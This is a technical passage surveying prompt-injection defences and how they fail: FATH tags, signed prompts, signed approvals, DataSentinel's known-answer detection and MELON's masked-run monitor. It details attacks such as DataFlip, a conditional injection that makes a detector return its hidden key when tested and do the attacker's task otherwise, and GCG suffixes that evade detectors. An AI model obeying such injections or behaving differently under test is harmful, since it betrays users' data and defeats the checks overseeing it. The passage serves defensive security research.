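The researchers also attacked Llama 3 by optimisation, searching for a string of characters that would make the model obey an instruction to print a specific word. The attacker knew the prompt and the model's parameters but not the tags of the request he was attacking, so he optimised the string against five other sets of tags. The attack succeeded 70% of the time without a defence and 0% against FATH. The 0% is not very reassuring, because an attack in plain English had worked about 30% of the time on the same model. The two attacks had different goals, but the most likely explanation is that the optimisation search was poor.

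To compare how much FATH's tags and policy each contributed, Wang, Wu and colleagues removed them in turn on GPT-3.5 and wrote a new adaptive attack for each version. The attacks succeeded 6%, 7% and 18% of the time on the three tasks without the tags, and 34%, 38% and 56% of the time without the policy. The comparison is rough because the attacks may not have been equally strong, but the secret tags seem to have contributed less than the policy, which an attacker could read in the paper.

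Independent tests of FATH are scarce, and it was not among the twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested it on newer models in *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization*, but they were proposing a rival scheme and so had a reason to look for weaknesses.

In the first attack, the attacker presents his answer as a fact that the authorised section of the reply must contain, whether or not the model notices an injection. This worked 33% of the time on GPT-5-Chat and 22% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash when the attacker wanted his own question answered, and 5% and 42% when he wanted a web address in the reply. In the second attack, he asks the model to put his answer in the authorised section and a harmless note about ignored text in the other. For questions, this worked 54% of the time on GPT-5-Chat and 49% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

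FATH did far better against the standard attacks in AgentDojo than against the tailored ones. Weng and colleagues found that it reduced the attack success rate from 69.4% to zero on GPT-5-Chat, from 69.4% to 2.8% on DeepSeek-Chat and from 44.4% to 13.9% on GPT-4o-mini. The tailored attacks used different tasks, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring. But the tailored attacks refer to the tags only by their purpose, so they would work just as well against much longer tags.

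### A genuine tag on the wrong text

An HMAC code ordinarily depends on the message it authenticates. FATH's fourth tag cannot depend on the summary, because the application generates the tag before the model writes the summary. The parser only searches the reply for a string and computes nothing from the summary, so eight random digits would work equally well.

A match proves that the model put this text under the tag for this request. The parser can't establish that the text answers the user's request and not the attacker's, which is what she needs to know. The model chooses which text goes under which tag, and it reads the attacker's email with all five tags in its prompt. So the attacker doesn't need to discover the fourth tag if he can get the model to use it for him.

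The cryptographic definition of forgery leaves out the case where an attacker persuades the key holder to tag a message. An office has the same problem if its bank honours any letter with the company stamp on it and the clerk who keeps the stamp also opens the post. If the clerk believes everything he reads, an outsider can write to him and get a letter stamped, however hard the stamp is to copy.

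A real message authentication code would not stop the attack either. The application could compute an HMAC over the finished summary to prove that nobody altered it afterwards, but the attacker would already have influenced what the model wrote.

### Signing the prompt before the model reads it

Several later designs check the input instead. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov et al., 2025) proposes authenticated prompts as part of a security framework. Software computes a hash from each input's content, origin and other details, and validates it before the model processes the text. If the hash doesn't match, the application can reject the input. *A2AS* compares this to how web services sign requests with HMAC.

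An email assistant example from Neelou and colleagues shows the limits of their method. The assistant retrieves a week's emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward data to an attacker. The whole batch arrives inside a tag with an integrity hash. The hash is valid because the batch came from the email tool and nobody altered it on the way. Protection therefore depends on a separate passage in the prompt that tells the model not to follow instructions from tools. In the example, the model follows this passage and reports the injection. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that models may interpret such passages differently and that small models may not reason well enough to apply them. They report no measured attack success rates.

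*Prompt Fencing* uses digital signatures. The application divides the prompt into segments and labels each one with its source, its type and whether it is trusted. It then signs the text together with the label. A gateway, which is ordinary software in front of the model, checks the signatures and rejects the entire prompt if any of them is invalid. An attacker who closes his own segment and opens a fake trusted one can't sign it, and the gateway stopped the one forgery that the experiment included. (This creates a smaller problem. Anyone who puts a fake segment in an email can stop the assistant from processing the inbox at all. The proposal leaves such denial of service out of its scope.)

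The main experiment asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate restaurant reviews, some of which contained an instruction to output a particular rating. The injections succeeded in 260 of 300 attempts without the defence and in none of 300 with it. The signatures can't explain this result. The injected instructions imitated the end of a review and a system note but did not forge any signed segments, so they gave the gateway nothing to reject, and the models don't verify signatures. The models did see new labels on the reviews and explicit rules in the prompt against obeying text with an untrusted label. The same labels and rules would probably have worked as well without signatures, but the experiment did not test this, nor did it include attackers who adapted to the rules.

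The proposal acknowledges that fencing "addresses authentication but not interpretation". In the inbox example, the application would correctly label the attacker's email as untrusted and attach a valid signature, but the model could still follow the instructions in the email.

*Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) extends signatures to the prompts that an agent writes for itself as it breaks a task into steps. Each new prompt carries the signature of the prompt it came from and a copy of the user's original request. It also inherits a list of permissions, which can shrink from step to step but never grow. The agent signs each step with its own key, so if the attacker's email hijacks the agent, the agent will sign the attacker's step too, and the signature will correctly show that the agent produced it.

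Unlike the earlier schemes, this one has software check again before a tool runs. For the email tool, the software verifies the signature and checks that the inherited permissions allow the action. If the user's request for a summary came with permission to read emails but not to send them, the attack fails even if the email has completely misled the model. If the permissions also include sending, because the user often asks for replies, the email the attacker wants sent can go out. Rajagopalan and Rao say that their method does not verify intent or prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions.

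### Refusing actions that lack a signature

When software controls an action, it can enforce a signature exactly, because the action either runs or it doesn't. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, built a monitor that does this for an agent that manages files. The monitor admits only properly signed records to the agent's context and allows deletions only within the scope of a token. It rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records. Across all 1,350 trials, no file outside a token's scope was deleted, despite 83 attempts.

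Leong calls this a test that the software works, not an estimate of how well it would resist a clever attacker, because the checks are designed to give the same result every time. The more telling result came from 42 trials in which an agent with a valid token received a harmful request through an authenticated channel. In 31 of them, the agent deleted files that the token allowed it to delete. The token proved that the agent was allowed to delete files in that folder, but not that anyone wanted them deleted.

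The remedy is to make the signature cover the particular action. Weng and colleagues propose an alternative to FATH that does this. Before the agent starts, a member of staff writes out the steps of the task, with the tool for each step and the arguments it may receive. Each step includes a hash of the next, so a single signature at the start fixes the whole sequence. Software then releases one step at a time and refuses any tool call that doesn't match the current step.

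In 85 test cases, the attacker tried to change the details of a payment the user had authorised, such as the payee or the amount. Without the defence, he succeeded 51.8% of the time on DeepSeek-Chat and every time on GPT-4o-mini. With the defence, he never succeeded in these cases, and his success rate on AgentDojo was zero on three models and 8.3% on GPT-4o-mini. All the AgentDojo successes came from a task in which he only wanted the model to mention a certain hotel. The signature covers tool calls but not the model's text, so in the inbox example it could stop the forwarded email but not a false summary. The scheme also needs somebody to know the steps beforehand, which rules out open-ended assistants.

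The user can sign an unplanned action when it comes up. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for an approval to protect anything. A compromised agent must be unable to produce it, and it must commit to exactly the action that then runs. A "yes" typed in the agent's own chat fails the first condition, because anyone who can write in that chat can supply it. A one-time code fails the second, because the agent can use it for a different action.

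Their design meets both with a gateway on a separate machine. If the agent asks to send an email, the gateway stores the complete call, including all recipients and the text, and computes a hash of it. The gateway then generates a description from the stored call, not from the agent's account of it, and shows it to the user on her phone. If she agrees, the phone signs a value that commits to the hash. The gateway checks the signature and runs the stored call once. The agent can't change a recipient afterwards because it can't alter the stored call.

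The phone's private key is still a secret, and an attacker who obtained it could approve anything. But the key never enters the prompt, so no email can make the model reveal or use it. FATH, by contrast, puts the fourth tag in the prompt and leaves its use up to the model.

The approver can still make mistakes, and her accuracy depends heavily on what she sees. In one test case, a compromised agent addressed a report to the user's boss, as instructed, but added a blind copy to the attacker. Kodathala and colleagues used 15 language models as stand-ins for the approver. All 15 approved the email when given the agent's own description, which omitted the blind copy, and all 15 refused it when given the gateway's. Across all the attacks, the gateway's description raised the share that the models caught from 30% to 98%, though they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks.

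An agent that flooded a simulated approver with requests still got a harmful action approved 45–60% of the time. The signature on such an approval is valid, so the gateway will carry out the action. The researchers did not test human approvers.

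## Known-answer detection and its hidden key

Unlike random markers and FATH, known-answer detection tests an email before it reaches the model working on the user's request. It first gives the email to a model with the much simpler job of repeating a random key. If the model doesn't return the key, something in the email has probably interfered with that job, and the software can keep the email away from the assistant.

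In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) credit known-answer detection to a 2022 Twitter post by Yohei Nakajima, an investor and programmer. Several of them had formalised it in a 2024 benchmark of attacks and defences, where it was the most promising existing detector.

### The test

In the inbox example, the software takes four steps for each email:

1. It draws a random key, for instance seven letters.
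2. It writes a test instruction that asks a model to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows.
3. It adds the email after the instruction and sends both to a detection model, which need not be the model behind the assistant.
4. It searches the reply for the key. If the key is there, the software passes the email to the assistant. If the key is missing, it flags the email.

In symbols, the software flags a text x if

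k ∉ g(s(k) ‖ x)

where k is the key, s(k) is the test instruction that contains it, and g(…) is the detection model's reply.

An injection that makes the assistant drop its task and forward a message will probably have a similar effect on the detection model, which then writes about forwarding messages and leaves out the key. The key has to be secret because the software checks only whether it appears in the reply, so an attacker who knew the key could tell the model to write it.

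When Liu and colleagues used an ordinary model with no special training as the detector, it raised false alarms on 1–10% of clean texts, depending on the type of text. It also missed up to 21% of texts contaminated by NeuralExec, an attack that surrounds the injected instruction with strings optimised on the assistant's model.

Giving the test to the assistant's own model doesn't make the test reliable, because a model can ignore an instruction during the test and follow the same instruction afterwards, depending on what else is in the prompt. Liu and colleagues tried this with StruQ and with SecAlign, another way of training a model to resist injections, using texts they had optimised against the test. The StruQ detector missed 99% of the texts, and 5% of those it missed still made the same model carry out the attacker's task. For SecAlign, the figures were 95% and 4%. The model's score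 on the user's task also fell, from 0.65 to 0.45 with StruQ and from 0.70 to 0.50 with SecAlign.

### A detector trained to be hijacked

DataSentinel trains the detection model to be easier to hijack than an ordinary model. The software uses this model's reply only to check for the key, which limits the risk of making it easier to hijack. The more readily the model follows injected instructions, the more often its reply omits the key.

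Liu and colleagues set up the training as a game. The attacker picks a contaminated text x_c that should make the detection model g return the key and also make the assistant's model f produce the output he wants, y_e. The defender adjusts g to stop him. The full objective is

min over g of { mean[ max over x_c of ( −ℓ(k, g(s(k) ‖ x_c)) − α·ℓ(y_e, f(s_t ‖ x_c)) ) ] + β·mean[ ℓ(k, g(s(k) ‖ x_t)) ] }

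Here s_t is the user's instruction, x_t is a clean text, and ℓ is a loss that gets smaller as the model's output gets closer to the desired one. The inner maximum represents the attacker, whose first term rewards making the detector output the key and whose second rewards making the assistant produce the output he wants. The outer minimum represents the defender, who makes the detector less likely to output the key when the text is contaminated and, through the last term, more likely to output it when the text is clean. The weights α and β were both 1 in the main experiments.

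The attacker in this game knows the key only because the defender is simulating the attack. Liu and colleagues assume that a real attacker doesn't know the key but knows everything else, including the parameters of both models and the wording of the test. They call this realistic because cryptography also assumes that only the key is secret.

Solving the game exactly would require searching all possible texts, so they approximated it. The simulated attacker could only vary a short string placed between the clean text and the injected instruction, and the same string had to work for all the training texts. In each round, a search method called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) changed the string token by token, using the models' gradients to choose the replacements. After ten GCG steps, the detector trained for 500 steps on the result. Three rounds were enough, and the process took about three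 hours on one graphics card.

This search produced a string of meaningless fragments, so the detector learned to handle gibberish followed by a plain instruction. In principle, the inner maximum also covers a well-written email that mentions the test, but the approximate search was very unlikely to find one.

DataSentinel did very well in its first tests. Liu and colleagues used seven text tasks, including spam detection, grammar correction and summarisation, and each served as both the user's task and the attacker's. Across 35,700 contaminated texts from nine existing attacks, DataSentinel missed at most 7% in any setting, and it raised false alarms on at most 1% of clean texts. A check took about 1.6 seconds, while the assistant's model took 15.3 seconds to do its task.

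They also tried three adaptive attacks, with sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative) as the attacker's task:

- One was a conditional injection, an instruction that asks for one behaviour under test and another in real use. It told the model to repeat the designated text if asked to, and otherwise to do the attacker's task. DataSentinel missed none of these.
- Another asked the model to do the attacker's task and then the original task as well, so that the key might still appear. DataSentinel again missed none, while the untrained detector missed up to 35%.
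- The last used GCG to optimise the whole text. The attacker didn't know the key, so he drew a new random key at each of 50 steps and looked for text that would work whatever the key was. DataSentinel missed at most 6% of these texts on six of the seven user tasks, but 87% when the user's task was also sentiment analysis.

Liu and colleagues explain the 87% by noting that an attacker whose task is the same as the user's doesn't have to inject an instruction and can instead choose words that lead the model to the wrong answer. An email that lies about a meeting would also pass the test, because known-answer detection tests for instructions and can't check facts.

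The conditional injection is the more important result in hindsight. It worked on the assistant's model, scoring between 0.65 and 0.97 without a detector, but the detector caught it every time. A few months later, another team used the same idea and got nearly all of its attacks through.

### Two kinds of miss

Sarthak Choudhary and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison describe that attack, which they call DataFlip, in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, a paper for the AISec 2025 workshop. They begin by writing down what known-answer detection requires of the detection model when a text contains an injection:

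- The model must not follow the test instruction, so the key stays out of the reply.
- The model must follow the injected instruction and produce the output that it asks for.

Known-answer detection works only if the detection instruction and the injected instruction lead to different outputs. They nearly always do when the attacker doesn't know about the test, because an instruction to forward an email has nothing to do with a key of seven random letters. But the attacker writes the injected instruction, and if he writes it so that following it produces the key, the detection model can behave exactly as its designers intended and still let the email through.

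A miss can therefore come about in two ways. In a miss by resistance, the detection model ignores the injection and carries out the test. Call the probability of this e₁. In a miss by obedience, the model follows the injection, and the injection leads it to output the key. Call the probability that the model follows the injection e₂. The total is

P(miss) = e₁ + e₂·I

where I is 1 if following the injection produces the key and 0 if it doesn't. For an ordinary attack I is 0, and the miss rate is just e₁. For an attack designed around the test I is 1, and the miss rate is e₁ + e₂.

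DataSentinel's training makes the model more inclined to follow injections, which lowers e₁ and raises e₂. If the training succeeded completely, the model would always follow the injection, so e₁ would be 0 and e₂ would be 1. The detector would then catch every ordinary attack and miss every attack designed around the test. A less perfect detector catches an attack of the second kind only when it follows neither instruction properly, for example by writing nonsense.

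The formula is a slight simplification, because a model can act on a conditional instruction but take the wrong branch. In that case I is slightly below 1, and the exact shortfall has to be measured by experiment.

### Using a secret without knowing it

There are 26⁷ strings of seven capital letters, or about 8 billion, so an attacker has practically no chance of guessing the key. Choudhary and colleagues accept this, but they dispute another assumption behind known-answer detection, that the key will appear in the reply only if the model has followed the test instruction.

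The detection model has to read the key to repeat it, so the key is in the prompt, a few words above the attacker's text. The attacker can't see the key, but an injected instruction can tell the model to find the string it was asked to repeat and write it out.

To measure how often this works, Choudhary and colleagues ran the trained DataSentinel detector with 500 different random keys. The injected instruction asked the model to return the key and end with a signature word. This word distinguished misses caused by the injected instruction from those where the model had only carried out the test and so had no reason to write it. The detector returned both the key and the signature word in 94.8% of trials, and using other signature words made no significant difference.

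Secrecy therefore gave the defender very little protection. Even if an attacker who knew the key succeeded every time, hiding it would have stopped only about five attacks in a hundred. For this detector, the design-aware attacker is nearly as powerful as the all-knowing one. A longer key wouldn't help, because the attack doesn't depend on guessing it.

The key meets the usual conditions for a legitimate secret. Software can replace it before every test, and the attacker never learns it, even when his attack succeeds. The attack works without a leak because the attacker only needs the key to pass from the prompt to the model's reply, and then to the software that checks for it.

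Liu and colleagues' comparison with cryptography also fails here. A cipher or an HMAC puts the key and the message through a fixed calculation, and no message can instruct that calculation to print the key. A detection model, however, takes instructions from the text it is testing, and DataSentinel trains it to be especially likely to follow them.

It also wouldn't help to choose a test whose answer doesn't appear in the prompt, such as asking the model to add two numbers and checking for the result. The attacker can refer to the whole test as easily as to the key, so an injected instruction could still tell the model to answer the question it was asked before the email began.

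### What DataFlip achieved

DataFlip is a conditional injection written by hand. If the model finds the test instruction earlier in the prompt, it is to return the key and stop. Otherwise, it is to do only the attacker's task. The detection model's prompt contains the test instruction and the assistant's doesn't, so the two models respond differently to the same text.

The attacker needs to know the wording of the test, which the DataSentinel paper includes, but he doesn't need the key or access to either model's parameters. This makes him weaker than the attacker Liu and colleagues allowed for.

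The experiments used the Mistral-7B detector that Liu and colleagues had trained and released. Choudhary and colleagues used the same seven tasks and tested 600 texts for each task the attacker might want done, always with a different user task. The table gives the share of texts the detector caught, followed by the attacker's score with four models as the assistant.

| Attacker's task | Caught by detector | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-R1 |
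|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate sentences | 11.8% | 51.5% | 58.2% | 38.3% | 51.2% |
| Grammar correction | 2.5% | 42.2% | 50.3% | 24.0% | 14.3% |
| Hate speech detection | 1.3% | 45.0% | 64.5% | 48.8% | 64.0% |
| Natural language inference | 12.7% | 72.8% | 74.2% | 53.0% | 62.7% |
| Sentiment analysis | 6.3% | 59.8% | 88.8% | 52.7% | 71.3% |
| Spam detection | 5.0% | 59.3% | 84.3% | 50.3% | 70.7% |
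| Summarisation | 53.5% | 11.5% | 14.4% | 8.9% | 10.4% |

The abstract of the version with these results gives a lowest detection rate of 1.5% and a highest success rate of 88%, close to the table's 1.3% and 88.8%.

The scores in the last four columns are stricter than an ordinary attack success rate. A text scores zero if the detector catches it. Otherwise, its score depends on how well the assistant's model did the attacker's task. If the model obeyed the attacker but mistook a spam message for a genuine one, the attack counts as a failure. Some low scores therefore only reflect that the model is bad at the task. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored only 1.1% on grammar correction when asked directly.

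Comparing the attacker's scores with and without the detector better shows what it contributed. For sentiment analysis on Claude Sonnet 4, the attacker scored 93.8% without the detector and 88.8% with it. For spam detection on GPT-4.1, the scores were 62.5% and 59.3%. GPT-4.1 scored 98% on the same task when asked directly, so its tendency not to follow the injection probably lowered the attacker's score far more than DataSentinel did.

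The detector caught 53.5% of the texts with an injected summarisation task, but less than 13% on the other six tasks. It flagged almost no clean texts, whereas random flagging would flag about half of them, so Choudhary and colleagues are unfair to call the summarisation result hardly better than random chance. The detector did best on summarisation because Liu and colleagues had used that task in training, but an attacker can choose a different one.

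The results show that a conditional injection can get an email past the detector and change what the assistant's model writes. None of these tasks involved tools, so they didn't measure how often the assistant would go on to forward a message.

DataFlip succeeded where the earlier conditional injection had failed on the same kind of detector. It describes the test instruction much more exactly, tells the model to stop once it has written the key, and leaves out the harmless text that came first in the earlier attack. Choudhary and colleagues didn't test these changes separately, so it isn't clear which of them mattered. The contrast shows how little one handwritten attack can establish, since Liu and colleagues had thought of the right attack and tested it, and its failure made the defence look sound.

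### Did the training make things worse?

Choudhary and colleagues also ran DataFlip against Mistral-7B without DataSentinel's training. The comparison supports their prediction that a less resistant model would be more obedient, but the numbers need careful interpretation.

| Attacker's task or type of clean text | False alarms, untrained | False alarms, trained | DataFlip misses, untrained | DataFlip misses, trained |
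|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 92% | 0% | 7.0% | 46.5% |
| Hate speech detection | 82% | 0% | 10.0% | 98.7% |
| Grammar correction | 81% | 0% | 4.5% | 97.5% |
| Duplicate sentences | 100% | 0% | 11.7% | 88.2% |
| Natural language inference | 97% | 0% | 8.5% | 87.3% |
| Spam detection | 79% | 1% | 4.8% | 95.0% |
| Sentiment analysis | 85% | 0% | 10.5% | 93.7% |

DataSentinel's training raised the miss rate from 10% to 98.7% when the attacker's task was hate speech detection. It lowered the miss rate from 1.5% to 0% on a standard attack that combines several well-known tricks. Read alone, these figures suggest that the training did great harm for almost no benefit.

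The untrained model flagged 82% of clean texts in the hate speech set and 90% of the DataFlip texts. It seldom repeated the key, whether or not the text contained an attack, so its low miss rate doesn't show that it could recognise one. A detector that flags four out of five clean texts is also unusable in practice. After training, it worked well against ordinary attacks but hardly at all against DataFlip.

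The two papers also disagree about how badly the untrained method performs, since Liu and colleagues had reported a false alarm rate of no more than 10%. This may be because Choudhary and colleagues used the base version of Mistral-7B, which has not been trained to follow instructions. Comparing DataSentinel with an untrained detector that could reliably repeat a key would better test whether training increased the danger. The trained detector's high miss rates do not depend on this comparison.

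### Other ways past the detector

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, including DataSentinel. Their attack on DataSentinel redefined the task and reached over 80% accuracy on both tasks. It may work for a reason similar to DataFlip's, although it contains no explicit condition. A new definition of spam can affect how a model sorts messages but is irrelevant to repeating a key, so a detection model could accept the definition and still pass the test.

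Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, broke the detector by computation. They had full access to its parameters but didn't know the key. Using GCG, they searched for a single suffix of 20 tokens that would get injected text through when added to the end. They then tried it on 600 texts for each of six tasks. Without the suffix, DataSentinel caught everything. With it, 96.5% of the texts passed, from 90.0% for sentiment analysis to 100% for spam detection. (The paper's own text gives the result as 100%, which its table supports only for spam.)

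This result looks very different from Liu and colleagues' own test with GCG, where DataSentinel missed at most 6% of attacks on most tasks. One difference is that Liu and colleagues' search had to both get past the detector and control the assistant, and ran for only 50 steps. Datta and colleagues counted a text as successful once the detector passed it, whatever the assistant's model did afterwards. Their figure is therefore strong evidence that the detector can be fooled, but it doesn't show whether the same text would also control the assistant. They were also promoting a rival defence, SONAR, which deletes sentences that don't fit the user's request.

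An attacker who wants to send one malicious email will probably prefer DataFlip, which takes no computation and reads as ordinary language. The suffix matters more when developers try to repair the detector. If they trained it to recognise sentences about keys and tests, an attacker with a copy of the model could still search for a suffix that mentions neither.

### Possible repairs

Choudhary and colleagues expect that training the detector on DataFlip would stop the wordings used in training but not the general attack, since a conditional instruction can be phrased in practically unlimited ways. That objection applies to any defence based on training. Their more specific objection is that the detector would have to learn to follow injected instructions, so that it leaves the key out of its output, while refusing the ones that ask for the key, and these two goals conflict.

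They argue this but didn't retrain the detector to test it. A model could perhaps learn the distinction, but it would then have to judge whether a text contains an attack before deciding whether to write the key, so writing the key would just be an indirect way of answering "clean".

Another repair is to hide the wording of the test. DataFlip relies on knowing that wording, and the failure of Liu and colleagues' more loosely worded condition suggests that an exact description may help the attacker. Choudhary and colleagues reply that the attacker can reverse the condition. If he knows or guesses that the assistant's job is to summarise emails, he can tell the model to follow his instruction only when it is summarising emails, and otherwise to do as it was asked. The detection model then carries out the test, whatever the test is.

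They expect this to become easier as models get better at following complicated instructions, but again report no experiment. The defender could respond by making the test resemble the real task, for instance by asking for a summary that includes the key. This would make the attacker's condition harder to write, but the resemblance can't be complete because only the test has an answer fixed in advance. A hidden wording is also much harder to replace than a random key.

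The remaining proposal is to cut the text into slices and test each one. A conditional injection usually contains a plain instruction, such as a request to forward a message. If one slice contained the request without the condition, the detector would follow it and omit the key. Choudhary and colleagues call this fragile, because an attacker who knows about the slicing can write an injection that contains no plain instruction. They also point out that the number of slices soon becomes unmanageable.

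An email of n sentences has n(n + 1)/2 runs of consecutive sentences, so one with 20 sentences has 210. Testing them one after another, at 1.6 seconds each, would take more than five and a half minutes. Testing every run also creates more chances for false alarms. If each run had an independent 1% chance of raising one, a clean 20-sentence email would set off at least one alarm 88% of the time. The runs overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but even a very good detector could become a nuisance when used this way.

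Four of DataSentinel's five authors later worked on PromptLocate (2025), a tool that finds which part of a text an attacker injected. An application could in principle use it to remove that part and keep the rest. Datta and colleagues tested both tools on BIPIA, a benchmark that hides instructions in emails, code and other documents. The figures are success rates for fixed attacks that nobody had adapted to either defence.

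| Type of task | No defence | DataSentinel | PromptLocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 32.5% | 17.0% | 34.5% |
| Code | 83.0% | 46.0% | 59.5% |
| Question answering | 26.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Abstracts | 32.0% | 16.5% | 18.5% |

DataSentinel roughly halved the attack success rate, a much weaker result than in its original tests, and PromptLocate gave no protection on emails. The scoring was strict, because the language model that judged the replies was told to count any influence from the injection as a success and to lean towards "yes" when unsure. Even so, these attacks were not designed around a key or a test, so DataSentinel has trouble with unfamiliar material as well as with attackers who know how it works.

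Emails are also difficult for the detector, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because it responds to instructions and many honest texts contain them. If a colleague writes "please send me the figures by Friday", a model trained to be easily hijacked might respond to that instruction and omit the key. The original tests for false alarms used short texts such as film reviews, news items and text messages, which are not much like work emails.

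Choudhary and colleagues conclude that a sound detector must stop relying on the model to follow injected instructions. It would then be an ordinary classifier that detects whether a text contains an attack. They also suggest examining the model's internals, such as which parts of the prompt it attends to while writing the key, but they did not build such a detector.

Giving up the key would make detection worse. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, a classifier trained in the usual way raised false alarms on 10–98% of clean texts, depending on the type of text, and one trained through the same kind of game as DataSentinel still raised them on 30–72%. Asking a model to repeat a key detected ordinary injections much better than asking it for a verdict, as long as the attacker didn't know about the check.

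## Comparing an agent with a masked run of itself

Known-answer detection looks for any instruction that might distract a model, so it can flag a legitimate email that asks for something. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead examines what the agent is about to do. It runs the agent a second time without the user's request. If the agent still proposes the same action, the request probably wasn't the reason for it.

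### What a hijacked agent depends on

An agent's next action normally depends on what the user asked for as well as on what the agent has read. The same ten emails could lead to a summary, a reply or a calendar entry. Once an injection has hijacked the agent, the user's request hardly matters, because the agent is now working on the attacker's task. If u is the user's request, h the agent's earlier actions, o the text its tools have returned and a its next action, then

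after a successful attack: P(a | u, h, o) ≈ P(a | o)

in normal use: P(a | u, h, o) ≫ P(a | o)

MELON tests for this with a masked run, in which a neutral task replaces the user's request. The task asks the model to summarise the contents of a file and follow any instructions it finds there, which is safe because the software never carries out the tool calls from the masked run. Zhu and colleagues found that deleting the request instead worked less well, because a model that sees only tool outputs may imitate them and make arbitrary tool calls.

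Each time a tool returns something, the software takes these steps:

1. It puts everything the tools have returned so far into one block of text, and leaves out the user's request and the agent's earlier actions.
2. It gives the model this block with the neutral task and two worked examples.
3. It stores any tool calls the model proposes, alongside those from earlier masked runs.
4. It runs the agent normally, with the real request and the full history, but holds back the tool calls.
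5. It compares each real call with every stored one. If any pair is similar enough, it raises an alarm and stops the agent. Otherwise it carries out the real calls.

The software keeps earlier calls because the two runs can make the same call at different times. A hijacked agent may finish the user's task before starting the attacker's, whereas the masked run has no user task to finish first.

To compare two calls, the software writes each as a short description, and an embedding model turns the description into a vector, φ. The similarity of a real call c and a stored call s is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

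sim(c, s) = φ(c)·φ(s) / (‖φ(c)‖ ‖φ(s)‖)

Identical descriptions score 1 and unrelated ones score much lower. The alarm threshold is 0.8. The descriptions omit details that tend to vary between runs, so for an email they include only the recipients, and for a payment only the recipient and the amount.

### Two inboxes

Suppose the user asks for a summary of her ten emails, with a copy sent to her colleague Dana. If the emails contain no instructions, the masked run produces a summary and no tool calls. The real run proposes an email to Dana, and the software finds nothing similar in the store, so the email goes out.

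Suppose one of the emails tells the agent to forward a message to an outside address. The masked run follows this instruction and proposes an email to that address. If the injection has also hijacked the real run, it proposes an email to the same address, perhaps with a different subject line. The two descriptions are still identical, so the software stops the agent before it sends the email.

If the injection fails to hijack the real run, the agent proposes only the email to Dana. The masked run has still stored a call to the attacker's address, but the user gets her summary as long as the descriptions of the two calls are different enough. This is why MELON compares calls instead of raising an alarm whenever the masked run makes one.

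False alarms occur when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a text. If Dana's email asks for some figures and the user tells the assistant to deal with it, both runs will propose an email to Dana. Zhu and colleagues found nine false alarms in 97 harmless tasks on GPT-4o, or 9.28%. In one, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill, and the bill listed the account to pay. Zhu and colleagues argue that all nine were real security risks, because the user had let unverified text decide what the agent did. That is true, but people also want assistants to do jobs like paying bills. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), who proposed a later rival, *AgentSentry*, measured higher false alarm rates for MELON, 24% on GPT-4o and 14% on two other models.

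### The original results

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, whose simulated agents handle banking, Slack messages, travel bookings and office work. The version they used combines 97 user tasks with attacker tasks to make 629 attack cases. They also tested MELON with a simple form of prompt augmentation, which repeats the user's request after every tool output. The table gives the results on GPT-4o, averaged over four fixed attacks. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completed.

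| Defence | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Utility without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.06% | 69.08% | 80.41% |
| MELON | 0.24% | 58.78% | 68.04% |
| MELON with repeated request | 0.32% | 68.72% | 76.29% |

Three of the four attacks rarely worked even without a defence, so the fourth is more informative. It poses as an important message from the user and succeeded 51.03% of the time against the unprotected agent. MELON reduced this to 0.95%, or 1.27% with the repeated request. But MELON stops the agent when it raises an alarm, so an attacker who can't get his email sent can still prevent the user from getting her summary. As a result, utility under this attack fell from 54.05% to 32.91% without the repeated request.

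Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 cases across three models in which this attack got past MELON. In 48 of them, the attacker succeeded through the agent's text, for instance by having it recommend an expensive purchase. MELON can't catch this because it compares only tool calls. Comparing the agent's full replies raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 0.95% to 17.33%, because the wording differs between runs even when the tool calls are the same.

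None of the four attacks was adaptive. Zhu and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew about the masked run.

### What "provable" means here

The published title calls MELON a "provable" defence. The proof concerns an extended version that makes n masked runs, each with a different neutral task, and averages the n similarity scores. It raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold θ. Let μ be the expected score when the agent's action is malicious. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent scores is likely to stray from its expected value, then gives

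P(miss) ≤ exp(−2n(μ − θ)²)

With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and n = 100, the bound is e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. (Zhu and colleagues give 0.018%, which seems to be an arithmetic error.) A similar bound applies to false alarms.

The bound holds only if μ is greater than θ, and an adaptive attacker tries to write text that keeps μ at or below θ. Suppose he finds an instruction that works with the user's request but rarely with a neutral task, so that the expected score is 0.3. By the same inequality, the chance of catching him is then at most 0.03%, and extra masked runs make a miss more certain. The proof shows that averaging reduces random error in a detector that already works on the attack in question, but it gives no guarantee against an attacker who knows the design.

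### The retest

MELON's secret is mainly its procedure of running the agent a second time, together with the wording of the neutral task. Zhu and colleagues printed the wording in their appendix and released the code.

Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON with their automated search. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without a description of the defence and in 95% with the paper and the implementation. The next table compares MELON with no defence. The last two columns give the median number of queries before the first success, counting only scenarios where the search succeeded.

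| Model | Fixed attack, MELON | Search, no defence | Search, MELON | Queries, no defence | Queries, MELON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | 0% | 100% | 89% | 13 | 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 71% | 58 | 110 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 23% | 100% | 95% | 14 | 13 |
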